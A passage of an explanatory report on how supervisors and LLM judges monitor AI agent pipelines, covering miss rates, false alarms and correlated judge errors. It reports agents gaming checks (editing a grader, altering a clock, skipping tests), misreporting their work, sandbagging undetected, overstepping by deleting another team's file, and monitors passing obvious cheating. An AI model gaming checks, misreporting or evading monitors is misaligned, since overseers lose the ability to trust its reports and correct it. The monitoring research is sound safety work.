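A supervisor can also look for runs that differ from normal ones, without judging whether the work is correct. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system that does this while the agents are running. The system records when each agent starts and finishes, every call to a language model and every use of a tool. It also records how long these take, how many tokens they use and what the model writes.

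LumiMAS passes these logs to autoencoders, small neural networks that compress data and then try to reconstruct it. The researchers trained them on more than 2,000 simulated normal runs of each application. An autoencoder is better at reconstructing runs like those it was trained on, so a large error suggests that something unusual has happened. One network processes timings and counts, another processes the meaning of the text, and a third combines the two. After an alarm, two language model agents classify the fault and identify the agent that introduced it.

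Solomon and colleagues compared the combined network with a judge based on GPT-4o. Half of the test runs contained a fault, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Fault | LumiMAS accuracy | LLM judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 76.5% | 57.4% |
| Bias | 66.4% | 90.7% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 80.2% | 70.5% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94.1% | 54.7% |
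| False information planted in a database | 47.7% | 79.7% |

Averaged over all seven tests (three of them in the row for user requests), LumiMAS was right 75% of the time and the judge about 71%. LumiMAS took 0.057 seconds per decision and used no tokens, while the judge took 8.4 seconds and used about 2,200 to 6,600 tokens, depending on the test. A current model would probably make a better judge than GPT-4o, but it would still cost more to run than a small network.

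The malicious web page was easy to detect from the log because it sent agents into loops, which changed the length of the run. A biased answer takes about as long as an unbiased one, so the supervisor has to understand the text to detect bias. With the planted information, the combined network did slightly worse than guessing.

LumiMAS detected 76.8% of faulty runs but also raised false alarms on an average of 26.7% of sound ones. Suppose a tenth of the 10,000 weekly applications in the hiring pipeline contained an error. At these rates, LumiMAS would flag 768 applications with errors and about 2,400 without. The agent that classifies faults can dismiss some of these alarms. In the tests it reduced the false alarm rate by about 60%, though each decision requires a language model.

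An anomaly detector is better suited to sudden changes, such as an attack or an agent stuck in a loop, than to errors that have always been there. If the reading agent has misread foreign degrees since its first day, the normal runs will include that mistake, and Nowak's application will look ordinary. The detector may also need retraining when the employer replaces a tool. Solomon and colleagues note that LumiMAS doesn't specifically target verification failures.

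### Finding errors in long traces

Cemri and colleagues tested how well a judge based on OpenAI's o1 language model could find and classify failures in complete traces, comparing its labels with those of human experts. The judge found 77% of the failures the experts identified, and 83% of its labels were correct.

A supervisor with these rates would be useful for finding which faults are common, but it would miss almost a quarter of the faults. The shares in the MAST table are approximate because they also depend on this judge. The judge had to choose the right kind of failure from a list of 14, which is harder than deciding whether a run had failed.

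The o1 model is from 2024, and current models are probably better at this. The strongest auditors that Hall and Thompson tested were very good at detecting cheating, but an agent that cheats usually takes a suspicious action, such as changing a test, which appears in the trace. An agent that misreads a *licencjat* does nothing suspicious, so the supervisor can find the mistake only by opening the right document and knowing what the word means.

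### Finished work that isn't what the person wanted

An agent can complete a task and still disappoint the user by not doing it the way they expected. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) call this a delegation failure in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They searched 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities, mostly from people who build agents or use them for programming, and found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. They excluded cases in which the agent wasn't capable of the task.

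The largest group of failures (29.0%) concerned time and resources, and included agents that kept running without making progress. Another 26.8% were departures from instructions or plans. In 17.3%, the agent misrepresented something, such as what it had done, and in 15.7% it misjudged its authority, usually by doing more than the user had allowed. The remaining groups were much smaller.

A supervisor can catch many of these failures with outside evidence. One user found that an agent had reported updating 15 files but had left one unfinished. A supervisor could have compared the report with the files. If an agent is making no progress, a deterministic check can count repeated steps or stop the run at a spending limit. The supervisor needs the user's original words to notice a broken instruction, because the worker agent's restatement may have left something out.

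In the hardest failures, the agent passes the check but defeats its purpose. These made up only 1.9% of the reports. One user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked the tests to be skipped. Another user measured an agent by how quickly it resolved customers' problems, and it began marking problems as resolved before the customers had confirmed that they were.

In such cases, the outside evidence misleads the supervisor. Suppose the invented employer judged its writing agent by how few rejected candidates complained. The agent could improve its results by leaving the contact address out of its letters, and each letter would still be polite and accurate. A quality supervisor would object only if somebody had told it that candidates should be able to complain. The supervisor therefore needs to know the purpose of the work as well as the measure of success, but the person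 delegating the work often hasn't written the purpose down.

The Reddit figures show what people post about, which may differ greatly from what happens most often. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users about short scenarios, each illustrating one kind of failure. Of the 17 who read about an agent that gives in to the user despite contrary evidence, 15 had experienced this failure, although it made up only 1.4% of the Reddit failures. Across all 23 kinds of failure, there was practically no correlation between the Reddit and survey rankings.

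The total of 6,623 is probably also too low. The language model that searched the posts found about two thirds of the failures that human readers identified in a test sample. The model had already flagged most of the posts in that sample, so it may have missed a larger share of failures in the full collection.

The participants rated the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice. These ratings are only perceptions, and people who had never experienced a kind of failure tended to think it harder to spot than those who had. But they suggest that an employer shouldn't rely on complaints to decide what its supervisors look for. Nowak, for example, received a courteous letter and never saw the summary, so she has no reason to complain about a misread degree.

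## How many faults do supervisors miss, and how many false alarms do they raise?

A supervisor misses a fault either because it never reviews the case, or because it reviews the case and passes it. The miss rate is the sum of the two:

miss rate = (1 − coverage) + coverage × (1 − detection rate)

This gives the same result as the earlier formula, 1 − (coverage × detection rate), but also shows whether coverage or detection needs fixing. A better LLM judge won't help an employer much if most of the missed faults are in files that no supervisor opened.

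### Cases that the supervisor never reviews

Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, measured the two parts separately in a simulated disaster. Patients arrived over time and competed for a small number of hospital beds. They came in counterfactual pairs, who had the same medical condition but differed in one attribute, such as nationality, religion or phone brand. Arslan counted a pair as biased if the two patients had different outcomes.

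In one version of the simulation, a single agent assessed each patient, allocated the beds and audited its own decisions. In the other, nine agents divided the work, with four assessing patients, three allocating beds and two auditing the allocations. Arslan ran 192 episodes with 2,304 pairs in total, and varied the number of beds, the patient arrival rate, and whether the auditors could review one case per time step or as many as they needed.

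The single agent treated 6.9% of pairs unequally and the nine agents 6.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the single agent flagged well under 1% of its own decisions on each of the five rules it had to check, while the separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the rule. Arslan doesn't report how many of those flags were correct, so many of the auditors' flags may be false alarms.

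How much bias the separate auditors caught depended mainly on how many cases they could review. In this table, coverage is the share of biased pairs the auditors reviewed.

| Audit capacity | Coverage | Detection rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 100% | 81.6% | 18.4% |
| One case per step, in order of arrival | 65.6% | 85.7% | 43.8% |
| One case per step, riskiest first | 91.7% | 86.4% | 20.8% |

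When the auditors had limited capacity and reviewed cases in order of arrival, they never reached 34.4% of the biased pairs, and they reviewed but passed another 9.4%. Arslan had expected overloaded auditors to make worse judgements, because research suggests that time pressure has this effect on human auditors, but the detection rate hardly changed. This is probably because the language model receives each case as a separate request, so the length of the queue doesn't affect how it reviews a case.

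The percentages imply that the auditors caught 31 of 38 biased pairs when they had enough capacity and 18 of 32 when they were overloaded. An employer that counted only the flags would see them fall by almost half and might conclude that its agents had become fairer.

The last row of the table comes from a follow-up experiment with the same limited capacity. The auditors first reviewed decisions that denied a patient a bed, or whose stated reasons mentioned a protected attribute. This raised coverage to 91.7%. The share of biased pairs caught also rose, from 56.2% to 79.2%, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. (The percentages imply that only 24 pairs were biased in this run.)

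All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rates may be quite different for current models. Some of the unequal outcomes may also be due to instability rather than bias, because their share is close to the 5% of decisions that changed after trivial edits in Basu and Chakraborty's tests. The coverage result is more reliable because it depends only on whether the auditors opened a case.

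The invented employer would need a different rule for ordering its queue. Reviewing rejections first wouldn't narrow the queue much, because most applications are rejected. Searching for mentions of ethnicity wouldn't help much either, because a model's stated reasons seldom include it even when it affects the decision. The employer could start with summaries that have an empty degree field, which would put Agnieszka Nowak's file near the front. But a summary that listed the wrong degree would go to the back every week, and an overloaded supervisor might never reach it. The supervisor should therefore use some of its capacity to review files chosen at random.

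### Cases that the supervisor reviews and passes

Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on labelled transcripts from METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025). The dataset contains 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of them by hand. The reviewers looked mainly for reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) and sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability).

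METR found 103 transcripts in which an agent cheated without any prompting. It found no natural examples of deliberate sandbagging, so it created some by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage its tasks. A second model then removed any mention of the instruction from the written reasoning.

METR gave each transcript to a language model in pieces, repeating the first five messages with every piece to show what the task was. The model returned a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false alarm rate of about 5%. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

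A year later, Hall and Thompson reran the test with two of METR's original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With false alarms still at 5%, the best detection rate rose to nearly 100% for reward hacking but stayed at about 80% for sandbagging. OpenTools' news summary of the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, puts GPT-5's detection rate for reward hacking at 98% and gives a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

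Newer models can't fully explain the improvement on reward hacking, because GPT-5 was also the best monitor in METR's original test. The two tests may have used different samples, since METR has published only the transcripts of tasks that were already public. There are so few natural examples of cheating that the choice of sample can change the results substantially.

The lack of progress in detecting sandbagging is probably due more to the evidence than to the models, because deliberately poor work can look just like honest poor work. METR found that hiding the worker agent's reasoning from the monitor made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference to detecting reward hacking.

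In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system for solving programming problems. It edited the function that graded its work so that every answer would pass, and wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would accept the result. Hall and Thompson also found trickier cases that the auditors missed.

Supervisors sometimes miss obvious cheating. METR describes an agent that was supposed to make a program run faster but instead altered the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. The agent even described the trick in a code comment. A monitor based on o4-mini gave this transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements without interfering with the timers. A confident explanation is therefore poor evidence that a supervisor made the checks it describes.

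The detection rate for sandbagging would be much lower if the agents were better at it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions. A second team couldn't reliably identify which ones. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), neither people nor automated tools succeeded in spotting them by reading the transcripts. The first team had trained the models to imitate weaker ones so closely that they gave no obvious hints. METR also warns against relying on transcripts to catch sandbagging.

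MALT covers only test tasks, so Hall and Thompson added a second dataset of risky behaviour by agents working for users. Detection rates may also change as the worker agents do. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), tests of unreleased models indicate that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Hall and Thompson also tried to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to classify the logs. They suspect that a different prompt would have solved this, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A refusal leaves the case unreviewed, so it lowers coverage, not the detection rate. This would be dangerous if the pipeline's software approved everything the supervisor didn't flag. For example, a rejection letter would go out even if the quality supervisor had refused to read the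 application. The software should require an explicit pass and treat a refusal or an empty answer as a case that still needs a review.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very good supervisor can be wrong in most of the cases it flags. Suppose the invented employer replaced its quality supervisor with one that detected 98% of faults and had a false alarm rate of 5%, roughly the best result for reward hacking. If 1% of the week's 10,000 applications contained a serious error, the new supervisor would flag 98 of those 100 applications, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 that had no serious error. About 83% of its flags would be false alarms.

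| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Sound cases | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 593 | 9,407 | 10,000 |

The precision is 98 / 593, or about 17%, so five flags in six are mistaken. There are 99 sound applications for every faulty one, and 5% of a very large group is more than 98% of a very small one. In general,

precision = (fault rate × detection rate) / (fault rate × detection rate + (1 − fault rate) × false alarm rate)

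The flags would still be useful. The 593 flagged applications would include 98 faulty ones, while a random sample of the same size would include about six. At five minutes per application, a recruiter would need about 49 hours to read the flagged ones, compared with 833 hours to read every application. Forty-nine hours is more than a full working week, but the recruiter would find nearly every error, provided that they still read carefully after hundreds of false alarms.

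According to OpenTools, Hall and Thompson's study found 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. The formula above would give this precision for a detection rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 5% if about 3.3% of runs contained a fault.

False alarms also add up across supervisors. If the bias, privacy and quality supervisors each independently flagged 5% of sound applications by mistake, about 14% of them (1 − 0.95³) would get at least one mistaken flag. That is about 1,400 files a week, or enough work for three full-time recruiters. The total would be lower if the supervisors tended to make mistakes on the same files.

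NIST, the US standards agency, had people check every case of successful cheating that its AI tool found in old test transcripts. This removes false alarms, but NIST notes that the tool may still have missed some cases. AISI adjusted its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had already found. AISI still describes its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

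### How the fault rate changes precision

The fault rate depends heavily on the worker agent. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often 20 models cheat as agents. It averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

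The rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%. In the table, the same hypothetical supervisor, with a 98% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, checks 10,000 runs by each of four models.

| Worker agent's model | Cheating rate | True flags | False alarms | Precision | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 78 | 496 | 14% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 784 | 460 | 63% | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 1,823 | 407 | 82% | 37 |
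| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 6,154 | 186 | 97% | 126 |

The supervisor is equally good in every row, but its precision varies from 14% to 97%. A vendor could therefore advertise a precision of 97% after testing its product on an agent that cheats most of the time, while a customer whose agent rarely cheats would get mostly false alarms. The supervisor also misses the most cheating where its precision is highest, with 126 missed cases in the last row and only two in the first.

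Gray Swan's scenarios are safety tests, so these models may cheat much less often in ordinary work. If an agent cheated in one run in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the supervisor's flags would be correct. The table also assumes that the supervisor detects every model's cheating equally well. A model that rarely cheats might do so more subtly, and the supervisor would then miss a larger share of its cheating.

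An employer that upgrades its worker agents should expect the supervisor's precision to fall, even if the supervisor is as good as before, because there are fewer errors to catch. The recruiters checking the flags would find that a smaller share of them were real errors, and might ask for a more lenient supervisor. Before agreeing, the employer should check whether the false alarm rate has risen.

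The fault rate can also change quickly when agents see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The supervisor in the table would have a precision of about 94% among agents with cheating neighbours, but only about 29% among the others.

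A sudden rise in flags deserves attention even if most earlier flags were false alarms. If agents share a workspace, the operator should also remove rejected cheats from it as well as blocking them. Vaid found that 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when they moved to a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

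### Moving the threshold

A supervisor that gives a score needs a threshold, the lowest score at which it flags a case. Lowering the threshold makes the supervisor stricter. The next table uses invented rates for the quality supervisor, again with 100 faulty applications among 10,000.

| Flags scores of | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Faults missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
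| 9 or more | 70% | 0.1% | 30 | 10 | 88% |
| 6 or more | 90% | 1% | 10 | 99 | 48% |
| 3 or more | 98% | 5% | 2 | 495 | 17% |
| 1 or more | 99% | 20% | 1 | 1,980 | 5% |

The employer can choose a threshold by working out how much reading time it takes to find each additional fault. Lowering the threshold from 9 to 6 finds 20 more faults and gives the recruiter 109 more files to read, which is about 27 minutes per fault. Going from 6 to 3 finds only eight more faults and adds 404 files, or about four hours per fault. The last step finds one more fault and takes 124 hours. Four hours might be reasonable to save a candidate like Nowak from a mistaken rejection, but 124 hours would be hard to justify.

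The right threshold also depends on what the supervisor does when it flags something. The privacy supervisor should use a higher threshold for deleting a sentence than for recording it, because a mistaken deletion does more harm.

Researchers often summarise a supervisor's performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. A perfect supervisor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. METR's best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

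These numbers are a poor guide to how a monitor will perform when faults are rare, even though they look nearly perfect. The AUROC includes performance at thresholds nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all sound cases. If 1% of cases are faulty, an employer needs to know what share of the faults the monitor detects at a false alarm rate of 1% or less. METR found its monitors useful when people had time to check some false alarms, but saw a lot of room for improvement when very few were acceptable.

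In practice, the threshold may have less effect than the table suggests. METR found that many monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, although GPT-5 did better. If nearly every score is 0 or 10, moving the threshold from 3 to 6 changes almost nothing. Adjusting the threshold also doesn't help when the supervisor misses a fault entirely. The transcript with the altered clock scored 0, so only a threshold that flagged every transcript would have caught it.

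The second look in Claude Code's supervisor involves a similar trade-off. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions were dangerous. At Anthropic's published error rates, the supervisor's quick answer alone would catch about 93 of them and raise about 840 false alarms, a precision of 10%. With the second look, it would catch about 83 and raise about 40 false alarms, a precision of 68%. Letting ten more dangerous actions through to avoid 800 interruptions may suit a programmer who would otherwise turn the supervisor off, but not an operator for whom one dangerous action could be a disaster.

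Developers can limit the second check to the most serious flags. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used GPT-5.6 Sol as a sceptical verifier of cases that a first check had marked as severe. This makes sense if severe flags lead to drastic action, because a false alarm then does the most harm.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of it. An estimate can still be accurate when auditors make individual mistakes, if the researcher knows the error rates well enough to correct for them. Nowak gains little from the employer having a good estimate of how many degrees its pipeline misreads, unless a supervisor also flags her own file before the letter goes out.

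## Do supervisors make the same mistakes as the agents they check?

An employer whose supervisor misses too many faults could add a second supervisor, but this helps only if the second catches faults that the first missed, and it may miss the same ones. A supervisor can also make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. If it misreads the Polish *licencjat* on Agnieszka Nowak's CV in the same way as the reading agent, it will approve the summary, however good it is at finding other errors.

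Suppose the reading agent in the invented pipeline makes a serious error in 1,000 of the week's 10,000 applications, and the supervisor checks its work by rereading every CV with the same 90% accuracy. If their errors are unrelated, the supervisor will read about 900 of those 1,000 CVs correctly and notice the mistakes. If the supervisor makes the same 1,000 errors, it will notice none of them, although its accuracy is still 90%.

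### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for asking several judges comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. Each member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and their errors are independent, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the majority's chance of being right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. (The group needs an odd number of members to avoid ties.)

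Suppose three LLM judges each catch 80% of faulty applications. The chance that at least two of them catch a given fault is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

so the majority catches about 90%. If each judge wrongly flags 10% of sound applications, the majority flags only 2.8%. Nine such judges would catch 98% of the faults and flag about 0.1% of the sound applications.

Now suppose that one faulty application in ten fools every judge, perhaps because it involves a foreign degree. Each judge independently misses one in nine of the other faulty applications. Each still catches 80% of all faults, but the panel does much worse.

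| Number of judges | Faults caught, independent errors | Faults caught, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Very many | Almost 100% | 90% |

Changing the voting rule doesn't remove this limit. If a flag from any one of three judges were enough, judges with independent errors would miss fewer than 1% of faults but would also flag 27% of sound applications. Judges with the shared weakness would still miss about 10% of faults.

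Adding judges can make the verdict less accurate. If nine judges each independently recognised a *licencjat* as a degree 40% of the time, a majority vote would recognise it only 27% of the time.

Judges can share errors without communicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists causes that affect several voters at once, such as shared evidence, shared concepts and shared methods. Language models have many such causes in common, since developers train them on much of the same text in similar ways.

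Shared evidence alone can lead supervisors to make the same mistake. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that Condorcet's theorem requires the truth to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, jurors also base their votes on the same evidence, and if it is misleading, adding jurors won't correct the error. In the same way, nine supervisors who read only Nowak's summary would all miss her degree.

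### How often models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors in more than 350 models, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who compared teams of agents.) For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

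On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. An employer that bought the two best models might therefore get two that make unusually similar errors.

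Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so two models that both answer wrongly are likely to agree more often than if they had picked wrong options at random. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both answer it correctly will also count as sharing an error, which would affect accurate models most.

Kim and colleagues then used some models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. A judge would mark a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. As a result, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, most of all those from their own provider. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong. The overrating was greatest in an arrangement people might naturally choose to save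 money, with a cheap worker agent under a stronger supervisor from the same provider.

Their third test is closer to the invented pipeline. Twenty models rated how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and people rated a quarter of the 1,800 combinations. For a typical pair of models, the two models' differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure may be too high, because an error in a human rating affects both models' differences. If the person rated a candidate too low, two models that rated the candidate correctly would both seem too generous.

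In a simulation based on these ratings, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Many of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable, but a good candidate whom one model underrates can't count on another model to rate them higher.

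### The effective number of votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of the datasets, the models decided whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the likelier of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled every item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

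To calculate the effective number of votes, write 1 for each wrong verdict and 0 for each right one. Let v be the variance of one judge's errors, and r the average correlation between two judges' errors. For k judges,

variance of the average error = (v / k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With n independent judges, r is zero and the variance is v / n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary just as much:

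effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

On MNLI, the main dataset, the correlation r was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. The first five judges already provide nearly two. No number of judges with this correlation can provide more than about 2.6, because the result approaches 1 / r as the number of judges grows.

The table compares the panel with its best member and with Kohli's prediction for nine independent judges with the same individual error rates. In RewardBench, another test, the judges chose the better of two answers to a question.

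| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges (predicted) | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On MNLI, the panel got two more items in 1,000 right than the best single judge. On the other datasets, it did worse than its best judge. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped, and the best of the stable methods closed only 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction.

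All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. They were all wrong on the other 9.1%, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so a split panel is a useful warning that the majority may be wrong.

A good argument for panels is that an employer rarely knows in advance which judge is best. Kohli notes that finding out requires labelled cases, and that earlier work by Verga and colleagues, which found that panels help, compared them with the average judge. Panels sometimes beat their best member too. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, the judges' errors were so correlated that 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every one of them.

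Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that even 32 judges were worth only about two votes by Kohli's measure. They also took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two members with models that ranked much lower but made different errors. The panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The gain is small, and they measured it on the same items they used to choose the replacements, but it suggests that the most accurate judges don't necessarily make the best panel.

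### From short questions to agents' work

Supervisors in a pipeline don't usually judge pairs of sentences. The sentence datasets are also limited because people often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. If all nine models apply a stricter definition of "contradiction" than most people do, they will all be wrong by the majority's standard, even though their reading may be defensible. On the items that every judge got wrong, about half of the confusions came from choosing "contradiction" too often.

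Kohli's other results suggest that contested labels aren't the main explanation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. The number was even lower on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about agents in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They collected 2,458 cases in which a judge had to decide whether an agent's work met one written requirement. The work was either a research report, averaging about 7,000 tokens, or a coding agent's trace, averaging about 49,000. Two groups of people labelled every case, agreed on 90% of them, and settled the rest by checking the evidence again.

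The errors of three leading judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7) overlapped by only 16.1% on the research reports and 20.6% on the coding traces. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, for example by treating optional steps as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

These overlaps are low, but higher than chance would produce. The judges' average error rates were roughly 7% on reports and 13% on traces. If overlap means the share of cases both judges got wrong, out of all cases at least one got wrong, independent errors would give overlaps of about 4% and 7%. The reported figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.25, so three such judges would be worth about two independent votes, compared with 1.7 at Kohli's correlation of 0.391. Supervisors of agents may therefore gain more from a second opinion than the sentence tests suggest,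 though much less than Condorcet's theorem predicts.

Asking the same judge again is less useful. Peng and colleagues found that taking the majority of several verdicts from one model helped at first, but the improvement mostly stopped after three to five verdicts. Repetition averages out random errors, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

### Judges with a different design

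*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests whether judges that work differently make different mistakes. It compares two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive LLM judges on 5,003 verdicts about essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, whereas an LLM judge usually reasons before it answers.

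The decision models were often about as accurate as the LLM judges, which cost 16 to 357 times as much, but the two had very similar weaknesses. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their 252 verdicts on these cases. The figure for the Decider was 86.5%. The LLM judges would have repeated about half of these errors anyway, because they often gave the same wrong answers on comparable cases.

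Shared errors limit what an employer can gain by using a cheap judge first and sending its doubtful cases to a more expensive one. Even when the cut-off for doubtful cases was chosen in hindsight, these combinations beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. They did save money, often more than half the cost of the best LLM judge. Replacing the cheap LLM judges with stronger models from the same companies didn't solve the problem, because the stronger models repeated most of the same errors.

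Contested labels matter here too. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on cases graded by several people, 62 were on cases where the graders had disagreed. The graders may also have followed conventions that the judges were never given. In a set of learners' essays, for example, 36% of the grades people gave were at the top two levels, which Jev and the LLM judges almost never used. The two kinds of judge may also be more alike than they seem, because the Decider is an adapted language model and an OpenAI model labelled some of its training data.

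### A model from another provider

The best case for using another provider's model comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. One model answered and another accepted or rejected the answers. They measured the benefit as

verifier gain = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all answers

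The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked those of another model in its family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. As models became more accurate, they also became more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. A model may recognise a bad answer to a question it would have got wrong, so these results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models share more errors. Lu and colleagues treated two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models as separate families, so a different family doesn't always mean a different provider.

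In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 samples of Claude Opus 4.6's work, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each sample contained five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

Song compared the mixed pair's result with two reviews by GPT-5.4, which found 52% of the errors on almost the same set. The mixed pair's remaining advantage could easily be chance, so much of the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The scoring program may also have underrated Claude's reviews, because it compared reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors, and Claude wrote 20 of its 30 first-round reviews in English.

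Other studies found no benefit from pairing models from different providers. In *RubricRefine* (2026), GPT-4.1 completed 86.1% of tool-using tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its verifier and 85.2% when it verified its own work. That difference is well within chance, and the Claude verifier was tested in only three trials. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge from Google's Gemma family and a large Qwen judge made errors that were more alike than those of two Qwen judges of different sizes. The useful combinations paired a model that was reluctant to give verdicts with one that gave them readily. Even so, the best combination got no more verdicts right than a small Qwen model did alone.

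The correlations also vary between studies. In *SynthAVE*, the average was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between families. In Kohli's panel, the difference was much smaller, and the most similar pair, at 0.60, came from different providers (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Another provider's model is still a sensible default, partly because judges tend to favour their own family's text (*Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026). But the invented employer would need to test both models on applications with known faults to find out whether they miss different faults.

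### Different information

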